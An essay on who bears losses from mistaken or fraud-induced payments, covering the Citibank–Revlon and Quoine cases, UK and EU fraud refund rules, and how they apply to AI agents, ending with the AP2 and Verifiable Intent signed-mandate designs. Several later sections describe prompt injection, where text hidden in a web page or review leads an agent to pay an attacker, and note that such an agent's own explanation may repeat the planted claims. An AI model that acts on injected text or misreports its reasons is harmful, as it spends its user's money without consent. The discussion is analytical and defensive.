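Notice is harder to judge when it depends on the agent's memory. Suppose the traveller told the agent in March about a bad knee that makes short connections difficult, and in June asked for the Lisbon flight. A human assistant would probably remember the knee. OpenAI's 2025 text notes that a long conversation may exceed what a model can process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If "notice" covers only what was in front of the model in June, the traveller bears the risk of a limitation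 they could not observe. It would be fairer to treat the agent as having notice of whatever the provider led the traveller to expect it to remember.

The best standard is probably to expect an AI agent to do at least as well as a competent human agent, and better wherever the product can do more. A provider could still lower this minimum for a particular task by saying so clearly. If the agent had told the traveller, "I don't check whether connections are long enough," and the traveller had replied, "Fine, just book it," the agent would have had a much better reason to think the $385 ticket was acceptable.

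## Payments made by mistake

An action can also be unintended when no agent misread anything. For example, a clerk paying a supplier types $50,000 instead of $5,000. The clerk is authorised to make payments of $50,000 and enters the correct password, so the bank sends the money. Courts dealt with such mistakes long before computers. They usually treat the payment as valid and then decide whether the recipient has to return it.

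### Errors the bank should have caught

Unlike most payment rules, section 4A-205, the Uniform Commercial Code's provision on errors in payment orders, refers directly to what the sender intended. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders*, covers three errors:

- the order names a payee the sender did not intend to pay;
- the order is for more than the sender intended;
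- the sender has already sent the same order and repeats it by mistake.

The section can move the loss from the sender to the bank only if the two have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. This differs from the procedures in section 4A-202, which verify who sent an order. The sender must prove that it followed the error-detection procedure and that the bank would have detected the error if it had followed it too.

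Suppose the bank has agreed to phone the company before making any payment over $20,000. The clerk means to pay the supplier $5,000 but orders $50,000, and the bank forgets to call. The company owes the bank only $5,000, and the bank has to try to recover the other $45,000 from the supplier. If the bank did call and the clerk confirmed $50,000, the company bears the loss and has to try to recover the money itself. If the mistake is a wrong payee or a duplicate payment, a company that proves its case owes the bank nothing on the mistaken order.

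Once the bank has notified the company of the payment, the company must also take ordinary care to spot the error and must report it within a reasonable time, which can be at most 90 days. If it fails to do so, it is liable for any loss the bank can prove the failure caused.

The section would cover only some of the mistakes AI agents make. An agent that pays a genuine invoice twice seems to have sent a duplicate, although the bank could argue that the agent composed a new order after misreading an update. An agent that pays the right supplier the right amount on an invoice the company disputes has made none of the three errors the section covers. It is also unclear what the company, as sender, "intended" if it only told the software to pay its bills and the software chose each payee and amount. A court could reasonably treat the intended amount as whatever the company owed, but the section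 contains no such rule.

When the bank bears the loss, it can claim against the recipient only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. Restitution means giving back a benefit that the recipient has no right to keep. Citibank found that this remedy can be uncertain when it tried to recover a mistaken payment.

### Citibank's $894 million

In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent about $894 million of its own money to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. *In re Citibank* (2022), the Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in the resulting lawsuit, describes how it happened.

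Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The loan was due in 2023. On 11 August some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million.

The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal, the amount borrowed, to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. Flexcube sent money out by wire unless someone overrode the default. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to do this by entering the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND.

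The employee who set up the payment filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. A second employee checked the work and a senior manager approved it, both believing that one field was enough. "Looks good, please proceed," the manager wrote. "Principal is going to wash." Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without giving an amount. The interest was supposed to go out, so the second employee clicked "yes".

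A second and third reviewer can catch one person's typing error, but these three all had the same misunderstanding. Two AI agents built on the same model could also share a misunderstanding and so fail to correct each other.

Staff found the discrepancy the next morning and at first blamed the software. By about 2:25 p.m. Citibank was asking for its money back. Managers acting for some of the lenders returned about $385 million, but ten other managers kept about $500 million. The loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because investors doubted that Revlon could repay it, so the lenders who kept the money avoided a likely loss.

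Under New York's general rule, someone who mistakenly pays a person with no right to the money can recover it, however careless the payer was, unless the recipient has changed position so much because of the payment that returning it would be unjust. The managers relied on an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court had adopted the exception in *Banque Worms* (1991), where a company told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million and then changed its mind, but the bank paid the lender anyway.

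The trial court ruled for the managers on 16 February 2021, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Judge Jesse Furman gave great weight to each lender having received exactly what Revlon owed it. He thought it reasonable to believe that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had paid on purpose, since no bank was known to have made such a mistake before. Loan market participants responded by adding "Revlon blocker" clauses to loan agreements to avoid the same result after future mistakes, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

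The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in September 2022 for two reasons. One was that the lender in *Banque Worms* was already entitled to repayment, while Revlon's lenders would not be for another three years. The other was that the managers had notice of the mistake, because they had four warning signs:

- Citibank had not told them that a repayment was coming, although the loan agreement required it to.
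- Revlon seemed unable to find the money. Nearly all of these managers had just authorised a lawsuit alleging that it was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back at least part of the loan for far less than its full value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an elaborate offer to other creditors to avoid having to repay this loan early.

The court asked whether a prudent investor who stood to lose from a mistake would have been worried enough to check, not whether the managers reasonably believed that the payment was real. The test requires more than a bare possibility of a mistake, but the mistake need not be probable. One phone call to Citibank would have been enough to check, and none of the managers made it. Six of the ten did not know that they had received the principal until Citibank asked for it back, but this did not help them, because the test depends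 on the information available rather than on what each manager noticed.

The real lenders had no incentive to ask whether the payment was a mistake, so the court had to consider whether an investor with something to lose would have asked. A merchant that receives an unusually profitable order from an AI agent is in much the same position as the lenders. Excusing recipients because they had no incentive to ask would excuse most people who benefit from mistakes.

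Judge Leval, who wrote the opinion, also questioned whether discharge for value could ever protect an accidental payment like this one, though the other judges did not join him on this point. He reasoned that the rule concerns payments someone makes to discharge a debt, and Citibank never meant to repay the loan. He saw an important difference between paying for a mistaken reason and not meaning to pay.

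### Trades at 250 times the market price

Whereas people at Citibank misunderstood their software, a case in Singapore involved two parties whose programs made a deal without anyone involved knowing. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a firm that traded on it automatically. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program normally supplied most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so the offers gradually ran out.

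Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The cheapest offers left included B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate had been about 0.04. B2C2's software used this fallback price whenever it had too few other offers to calculate a price from. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, citing the exchange's term that filled orders were irreversible.

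Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

No person knew about the trades when they happened, so the four judges in the majority considered what the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, had known and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected choices he had already made. The judges asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of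 such a mistake. They would also count anything he learned before the trades if he then left the software running.

Quoine lost on this test. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in abnormal market conditions, and that he knew nothing of Quoine's failure until after the trades. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. It relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a buyer who wanted old oats and got new ones. Under that case, a seller who notices that the buyer assumes the oats are old can still enforce the sale, unless the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats.

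Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told what had happened. At 6:15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Mance took this as proof that anyone could see the error. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, which can protect anyone who has innocently bought the bitcoin since. The majority drew the opposite conclusion from the email, because someone who had designed his software to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reported one. They also thought that what he learned after the trades came too late to matter.

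The majority had good reason to be strict, because traders who choose automatic trading give up the chance to check each deal, and a market cannot work well if the losing side can reopen trades whenever the price looks wrong. But its test depends on what the programmer knew, which fits language models badly. The developer of an AI agent has not chosen its response to any particular offer, so a court would usually find that the developer did not know of the mistake. A business could then keep almost any windfall its agent collected. Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the software works. It carries some risk of hindsight bias, but not much when the price is 250 times too high.

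### A proposed rule for unexpected actions

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for countries that want to enact it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on the action if the user "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this rule.

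The guide explains that Article 8 is mainly for AI systems whose output is hard to predict, and that it applies even when a system works as designed. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The article does not cover a person's typing errors. The Model Law does not affect a user's claims against the company that provides the system.

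The customers in *Quoine* could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. But Article 8 would not clearly decide the case. It refers to what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation would have known, without specifying whether that person is watching the screen, so it is unclear what B2C2 should have known at midnight with nobody watching. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to determine a person's state of mind when software acts for them, but left the matter to the courts.

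Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the rest of the Model Law, partly because of concern that it could interfere with national contract law. The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that countries consider the Model Law, but none appears to have enacted it. Businesses may adopt similar rules by contract before countries do so by law. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting contract terms that follow the Model Law in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the European Law Institute had not approved their draft as of May.

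### Valid first, sometimes undone later

Under all of these rules, the mistaken act normally takes effect, and the person who made the mistake needs a reason to undo it.

| Rule | Which mistakes count | What the other side must have known | What can prevent relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4A-205, sender against bank | Wrong payee, excessive amount or duplicate | Nothing, but the bank must have missed a check | No agreed procedure, or the sender did not follow it |
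| New York restitution, payer against recipient | Paying someone with no right to the money | Nothing, unless the payment covered a debt already due | The recipient changed position because of the payment |
| Singapore common law | A mistake about a term | That the other party was mistaken | The mistake concerned only the circumstances |
| Singapore equity | A mistake about a term, and possibly other serious mistakes | Enough that it should have realised, and it must have acted unconscionably | The mistaken party's carelessness, or harm to third parties |
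| Article 8 of the Model Law | An action the user could not reasonably have expected | Enough that it should have realised | The parties agreed otherwise |

A payment that nobody owed is easier to undo than a bad purchase. A company that pays an invoice twice can usually recover the second payment, even if the supplier never noticed, because the company owed the money only once. A purchase creates a debt, so the seller has a right to the price. In *Quoine*, the argument that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched failed because the contracts were valid. A buyer who wants the money back therefore has to undo the contract first, which generally depends on what the seller knew or should have known.

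The difference makes sense, because someone who received money for nothing loses little by returning it, while a seller has given something in exchange and may have turned away other buyers. But it doesn't help people who use AI agents to shop, because most of their agents' mistakes will be purchases.

### When a mistake looks like a choice

Evidence that a payment was a mistake does not necessarily show that the recipient could tell. Citibank's internal emails showed that its staff expected the principal to stay in the bank, but the lenders had never read them. The lenders had received notices from Citibank that mentioned only interest. The next morning, a fund administrator at HPS, one of the managers, wrote to express surprise at a full repayment that the notice did not mention.

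An abnormal price can help to prove both points, because the other side usually knows the market too. So can a duplicate order, or an order that makes no sense given what the buyer did a few days earlier. A technical explanation, such as an empty field or a broken price feed, shows how the mistake happened, but the other side usually doesn't know about the fault at the time.

Trying to correct a mistake promptly is good evidence that the complaint is not a reaction to later events. Citibank and Quoine both acted within about a day. A buyer who complains three weeks later, after the price has fallen, appears to regret the purchase. Complaining quickly does not rule out regret, though, and it cannot show what the seller knew at the time of the sale. A quick complaint may be more useful for limiting how much the seller relies on the deal.

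AI agents often make mistakes that leave little of this evidence. If an agent books a hotel on the wrong side of the city at the normal price, the hotel sees an ordinary booking. The agent's own records may not reveal the mistake either. Citibank's staff found the problem because the bank's records didn't match its payment. But an agent may write "chose the cheapest hotel" and then book the cheapest hotel, so its records match its action even though the principal didn't want the cheapest hotel.

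Sellers may find it harder to claim ignorance as they learn how particular agents fail. If thousands of users of one agent book the same useless product and immediately ask to cancel, the seller has reason to suspect a mistake the next time. The majority in *Quoine* required the programmer to foresee only the type of error, not the specific error. A seller that noticed the pattern and adjusted its software to attract more of these orders could therefore have the knowledge that B2C2 lacked.

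### The Lisbon flight as a mistake

Suppose the agent books the traveller twice on the same flight, for $385 each time. The airline has two tickets in the same name, so it should realise that nobody meant to buy both. This is a strong case under Article 8. A $3,850 fare for a seat that usually costs $385 would be less clear, because last-minute fares vary a lot and ten times the usual price is much less extreme than 250 times.

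The single $385 ticket with the unusable connection is harder still. The price was normal, and the itinerary showed the length of the connection. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the traveller's mistaken assumption that the itinerary would work is not a mistake about a term. Section 4A-205 would not help a company that had paid for the ticket by wire, because the airline the agent chose received the right amount, and only once.

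Article 8 would give the traveller a better argument. The airline knows its timetable and how long customs takes, so it should know that nobody expects to buy a connection they cannot make. The airline could answer that passengers with only hand luggage make the same connection, and it did not know who would bring a suitcase. It could also argue that the traveller should have expected the purchase, especially if the agent's provider had warned that the agent does not check connection times.

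If the traveller writes to the airline ten minutes after the purchase, the airline can probably still sell the seat to someone else. A refund would then be fair, but none of these rules gives a buyer the right to cancel just because cancelling would cost the seller little. If the traveller waits until the day before departure, the airline may have turned away other passengers, and even a judge who agreed with Mance would have less reason to undo the sale.

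## Payments made because someone was deceived

A thief who runs a fake travel site can take £300 from a traveller in two ways. The thief can trick the traveller into revealing a bank login and use it to send the money, or persuade the traveller to send the money for a flight that does not exist. The loss is the same, but payment law usually treats the first payment as unauthorised, because the thief made it, and the second as authorised, because the traveller made it.

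A deceived payer is mistaken, like the clerk who types an extra zero, but someone else caused the mistake to profit from it. Some people think the bank should therefore bear more of the loss, and the UK's highest court has considered whether it must.

### The £700,000 transfers

According to the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), someone phoned Robin Philipp in February 2018, claiming to work for the Financial Conduct Authority and to be investigating fraud at two firms, one of which held much of his savings. Over several calls, he and his wife Fiona came to believe they had to move their money to "safe accounts". In March, Fiona Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and told the bank to send £400,000, then £300,000, to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her each time to check that she wanted to go ahead. She said yes both times, and the couple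 lost most of their life savings.

Five days before the first transfer, a police officer visited the couple and warned them that she believed someone was defrauding them. But the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police, and once made a call appear to come from that officer's phone. Even after Barclays froze the account, they tried to send another £250,000.

Fiona Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have carried out her payment instruction while it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. All five judges disagreed. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, said that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction if the account has enough money, and that it is not the bank's job to judge whether the payment is wise. The bank's duty to take reasonable care applies only where the instruction is unclear or leaves the bank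 a choice, such as which transfer method to use.

Her lawyers also argued that the instructions did not reflect her real intention, because she thought the accounts were safe. Leggatt replied that an intention based on a false belief is still an intention. A victim of fraud is entitled to undo the transaction against the fraudster, but not against a bank that took no part in it.

This is a narrow sense of intention. Fiona Philipp meant to send £700,000 to those accounts, but she also meant to protect her savings, which the payments failed to do. Her instruction to Barclays covered only the transfer, so the court's approach makes sense as an account of what a bank agrees to do. It doesn't settle who should bear the loss, which Leggatt thought was a question for regulators and Parliament.

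### When an agent gives the instruction

Fiona Philipp had relied on cases about dishonest agents. In the best known, *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a company's chairman told the bank to send out money that he then stole. The judges in these cases held that a bank must make inquiries before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is trying to defraud the customer. The Court of Appeal thought the same duty could protect a customer whom an outsider had deceived.

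Leggatt disagreed because he thought the duty rested on the agent's lack of authority. He discussed the case of Sir Harold Reckitt, who went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques on his account. Terrington used one to help buy himself a Rolls-Royce. No sensible person authorises an agent to steal from them, and in 1929 the House of Lords held that the power did not cover this purchase, although Reckitt had told his bank that it applied "without restriction".

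A dishonest agent therefore has no actual authority, though the bank can usually rely on apparent authority. The bank loses that protection if it sees signs of dishonesty that would make a reasonable banker check, but pays without checking. It then cannot charge the payment to the customer's account, and the customer does not have to prove that a check would have exposed the fraud. Fountain Court (2026), a set of barristers' chambers, points out that this analysis departs from *Quincecare*, where the judge had assumed that the chairman's order was valid. Clyde & Co's *Apparent authority post Philipp v Barclays* (2024) notes that what should make a bank suspicious depends heavily on the facts.

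Peter Watts, a leading writer on agency law, thinks this asks too much of banks. In his view, the customer directly authorises the bank to follow the agent's instructions, so the bank should follow them unless it knows of the dishonesty or deliberately ignores it. Leggatt accepted that a bank's terms could provide for this, but would not read ordinary terms that way. A bank could therefore try to protect itself with a term allowing it to act on any request from a customer's enrolled AI agent, although an unfair term does not bind a consumer.

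The judgment does not directly decide what happens when an agent is honest but deceived. Suppose a clerk pays a convincing fake invoice. The clerk is trying to serve the employer, so the rule about dishonest agents does not apply. The bank would probably not be liable if the clerk's job included paying invoices and nothing looked wrong.

The court also left open whether a bank should sometimes delay a payment because it knows something the customer does not. An Australian judge had suggested in 1978 that a bank should not pay if a reasonable banker would know that the customer would not want the payment made if they knew what the bank knew. This would not have helped Fiona Philipp, because she already knew the amount and the country, and that the payees were unfamiliar.

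A person whose AI agent sends £5,000 abroad at three in the morning may know none of those things. The bank could answer that the agent knew, and that agency law often treats an agent's knowledge as its principal's. But that answer is less convincing if the bank has reason to think someone has manipulated the agent. The Australian test could therefore matter more for AI agents than it did for the Philipps.

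### Repaying victims in the UK

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, even though the payments still count as authorised. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) data notes define such a scam as one in which a consumer "is deceived into sending a payment", and give as examples deception about who the recipient is and about what the money will be used for.

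The victim's beliefs are therefore central to the claim, whereas in *Philipp* they made no difference. The scheme applies if the traveller pays a fake site for a seat that does not exist, but not if the traveller pays a real airline for a badly planned trip, which is a civil dispute.

The scheme has several limits:

- It covers individuals, very small businesses and smaller charities.
- It applies to transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the system that handles most everyday bank transfers, and does not cover cards.
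- Firms need not pay more than £85,000 on a claim, and may deduct an excess of £100.
- A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than most people would be.

The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but reduced it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost equally. The Consumers' Association argued in a 2016 complaint that making both firms liable would encourage them to prevent fraud, since the receiving bank gave the fraudster an account.

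In the scheme's first 18 months, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. The average repayment was about £1,050 per qualifying claim, so the cap is far above the typical loss. Firms found nearly a third of the 438,300 claims to be outside the scheme or otherwise ineligible, and the 88% excludes those claims. The Philipps' claim would have been one of them, because their money went abroad.

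Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less cautious. This is weak evidence against the common criticism that refunds make people careless, since the 3% also depends on how strictly firms apply the exception. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found outcomes for victims remain inconsistent. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) adds that fraud may have moved to payments outside the scheme. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026 and announce its decision in May 2027.

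### Fake bank staff and mismatched names in the EU

The EU's Payment Services Regulation takes a narrower approach to deception. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on it in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules would start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), so probably not before the second half of 2028.

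Under the agreed text, if a fraudster poses as a consumer's payment provider and manipulates the consumer into authorising a payment, the provider must refund the consumer in full. Freshfields explains that the consumer has to tell the provider and the police without undue delay. The provider can refuse the refund if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

Parliament's 2024 version, in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), also covered fraudsters posing as staff of other public or private bodies, which would have included someone posing as a regulator, as in *Philipp*. According to Binar, the final text covers only impersonation of the payment provider. This narrower rule is easier to justify as a matter of responsibility, because a bank has some control over how easily people can imitate its messages and none over how easily they can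 imitate a travel agency. But it makes a victim's refund depend on whom the fraudster impersonated.

The regulation also extends an existing check of payee names to all credit transfers. Before the customer pays, the provider compares the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account and must warn the customer if they differ. A provider that fails to do so must refund the payment, according to SZA's *In a Nutshell* (2026), though customers can opt out of the check. Binar reports a stricter rule, under which the provider must refuse the transfer if the names do not match.

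A name check would catch a fraudster who claims to be TAP Air Portugal and gives an account in the name of J. Smith, but not one who has registered a company called Lisbon Flight Deals and opened an account in that name.

### A stolen login in the US

US law strongly protects a consumer who is tricked into handing over a login, but gives much less protection to one who is tricked into sending the money. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if a caller pretends to be from the consumer's bank, obtains a password, a texted code or a debit card number, and uses it to transfer money. The furnished-device rule for borrowed cards does not apply, because the caller obtained the login by fraud. As with a stolen card, carelessness does not increase the consumer's liability.

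If a caller tricks a consumer into sending money through a banking app, the consumer has initiated the transfer, so it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer. The consumer may therefore not get a refund, though they might have if the caller had made the transfer using a six-digit code the consumer read out.

| | The thief tricks the customer out of a login and pays | The thief persuades the customer to pay |
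|---|---|---|
| UK | Unauthorised, so the provider refunds it unless an exception applies | Authorised, but often reimbursed up to £85,000 |
| EU, under the agreed regulation | Unauthorised | Authorised, with a refund if the thief posed as the provider |
| US consumer transfers | Unauthorised, even if the customer was careless | Authorised, with no general right to a refund |

The American distinction is hard to defend as a measure of fault, because both consumers believed the same lie. It is easier to defend as a rule about evidence, because a bank can often detect a login from a strange device, while a payment from the customer's own phone looks normal. The UK scheme keeps this distinction and still compensates many of the victims.

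### Who was deceived when the victim is software?

Someone can plant text on a web page that leads an AI agent to make a payment its user never wanted. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that holds a valid credential but is tricked into misusing it. None of the rules above mentions this situation. Simmons & Simmons report that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in a 2026 speech that traditional agency has depended on the agent being a legal person. Whether the principal is always responsible for an agent that is not a legal person remains a policy question.

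Lawyers will probably reason from more familiar cases, and three are plausible.

| The manipulated agent is like | Did the principal consent to the payment? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential | No | Usually the payment provider |
| A deceived payer | Yes, through the agent | The principal, unless a reimbursement rule applies |
| A disloyal employee | No, but the bank may be able to rely on apparent authority | The principal, unless the bank ignored warning signs |

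The comparison with a stolen credential has an obvious weakness, because the user deliberately gave the credential to the agent and the attacker never obtained it. But a thief can sometimes misuse a credential without taking it. One of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examples of an unauthorised transfer is a fraudster who hacks into a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. Planted text that controls an agent has much the same effect. The EU agreement may also support the comparison, because it treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster "initiates or changes" it, as Linklaters puts it. A bank would reply that nobody broke into anything, and that the agent read a public page and made its own decision.

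It makes more sense to treat the agent as a deceived payer when a fake shop fools it as it might fool a person. The agent looked for a flight, found what seemed to be one and paid. Under *Philipp*, the bank would be entitled to carry out the instruction. But a firm could reject the user's claim for reimbursement, because the UK definition requires a consumer to have been deceived, and this user was asleep and had never heard of the shop.

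That would be a harsh reading. The traveller wanted the money to buy a real flight and it did not, which matches the regulator's second example. It would also be odd to repay people who are tricked into paying a fake site but not people whose software pays it for them. The regulator could remove the doubt by stating that deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer.

The comparison with a disloyal employee explains how a payment can lack the principal's authority even though the agent holds a valid credential. Under the same comparison, a bank that had no reason for suspicion is protected. But Terrington wanted a Rolls-Royce, whereas an AI agent usually gains nothing and may have been trying to help its user. *Accountable partial understanding* also points out that manipulating a colleague takes social engineering, which organisations train their staff to resist, while anyone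 who can influence an agent's inputs may be able to steer it. Nor can a user vet every page an agent will read in the way an employer can interview a clerk and check references.

The right comparison depends on the case. Suppose the agent pays £300 to a fake travel site for a flight to Lisbon. It was carrying out its task but got the facts wrong, so the closest match is a deceived payer. Suppose instead that text hidden in a hotel review makes the agent send £300 to a stranger. The attacker chose the payee and the amount, and the payment had nothing to do with the trip. This is much closer to a thief using someone else's phone, and there is a good case for treating the payment as unauthorised.

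Banks could object that they receive the same valid request in both situations and that they did not choose the agent. The first point does not settle the matter, because US consumer law makes banks refund payments from a hacked phone even when those payments look genuine. The second is stronger. In the US, a bank could cite the furnished-device rule and argue that the user chose an agent that strangers can control. The user would answer that the rule covers the agent's own transfers and not an attacker's, so the dispute would again depend on who initiated the payment. A fair solution might require the bank to refund the user and let it recover the money from the agent's provider, which is better placed than either of them to make the agent harder to manipulate.

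### What the deceived party saw, believed and ignored

Disputes about deception, unlike ordinary payment disputes, need evidence of why the customer made the payment. In *Philipp*, Barclays could show that its customer had confirmed both payments, but the confirmations did not record why she wanted them. Asking for a reason helps only if the answer is true, and Robin Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the first payee before. Fraudsters often coach their victims to give such answers, so a bank's record of the stated purpose may contain the fraudster's story rather than what the customer believed. The messages and call records between victim and fraudster are usually better evidence.

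For an AI agent, the equivalent is an exact copy of what it read. A link to the page is not enough, because the attacker can change the page later or show software different text from what people see.

Comparing records can reveal much of what the agent "believed". If the payee's account number is not in the user's instruction and first appears in a hotel review, it almost certainly came from the review. If the agent searched for flights, compared three sites and paid the cheapest, which was fake, it probably took that site for a real one. The agent's own explanation is less reliable, because it may repeat claims from the planted text.

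A name-mismatch warning is meant to make a person reconsider a payment. If a bank sends the warning to an agent, and the agent pays without telling its user, the bank has arguably warned the payer even though the user had no chance to stop the payment. It would be hard to call that user grossly negligent for ignoring the warning. A user who had switched off such warnings, or had received one and told the agent to continue, would have a weaker claim. The record therefore has to show who received each warning, its wording, and whether anyone could still have cancelled the payment.

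Software could also respond to warnings better than people do. The Philipps ignored a police officer's warning in their own home because a fraudster had spent weeks winning their trust. A provider can program its payment system to hold every payment where the payee's name doesn't match the account until the user approves it. If that rule runs outside the language model, text on a web page cannot override it.

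## Signed records of what the principal wanted

Software outside the language model can hold suspicious payments and can also check payments against the user's instructions. The second check needs a record of the instructions that software can read and nobody can change undetected. A mandate is such a record. The principal approves it before the agent pays, and a digital signature exposes any later change. Two prominent designs are Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard and Google introduced in March 2026.

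### How an AP2 purchase works

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2 of AP2. The protocol's designers assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so they treat every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker and require ordinary software to do all the checking.

AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the user's credential provider (often a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be open (setting limits for a future purchase) or closed (covering one particular purchase).

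If the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart with the merchant. The merchant signs the cart, which signals that it will fulfil the order.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed cart.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
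4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its cart, and its processor checks the payment mandate and takes the payment.
6. The merchant signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it answers.

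The trusted surface is a screen that no language model controls, such as a wallet app, a browser or a separate part of the agent's own app. Without it, a hijacked agent could show the user one cart and get a signature on another. The hashes prevent a thief who steals a payment mandate for one cart from using it to pay for a different one.

### When the buyer is away

Users may also want an agent to buy something later, without them. AP2's examples are buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000.

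Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user must confirm this and authenticate, then approve open mandates containing the limits. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the wallet then check the purchase against every limit that applies to their part of it.

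The checking software treats any limit it does not recognise as failed. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm. For a one-off purchase, the agent must not present the same open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of its first attempt, which should stop it from making the purchase twice.

The user probably has the best chance to catch a misunderstanding when the agent repeats the request back. A traveller who reads "I'll book the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon, with any connection" may well object to the last part. In version 0.1 of AP2, the mandate for absent buyers could include a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. Version 0.2 defines no equivalent mandate field. The user still has to approve the restatement, but the signed record need not keep its wording.

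It also matters whose key signs the mandate. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the user signs with a key linked to it. In the other, the agent's provider shows the mandate to the user and then signs with the provider's own key. A mandate signed by the provider is the provider's statement that the user approved. That may satisfy an airline, which mainly wants someone reliable to vouch for the order. But it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider, because the provider produced it.

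### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft specification, numbered 0.1, that works in much the same way. It links three signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The credential provider | The user's email address, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
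| Intent, immediate mode | The user's device | The final cart and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| Intent, autonomous mode | The user's device | Limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | From 24 hours to 30 days |
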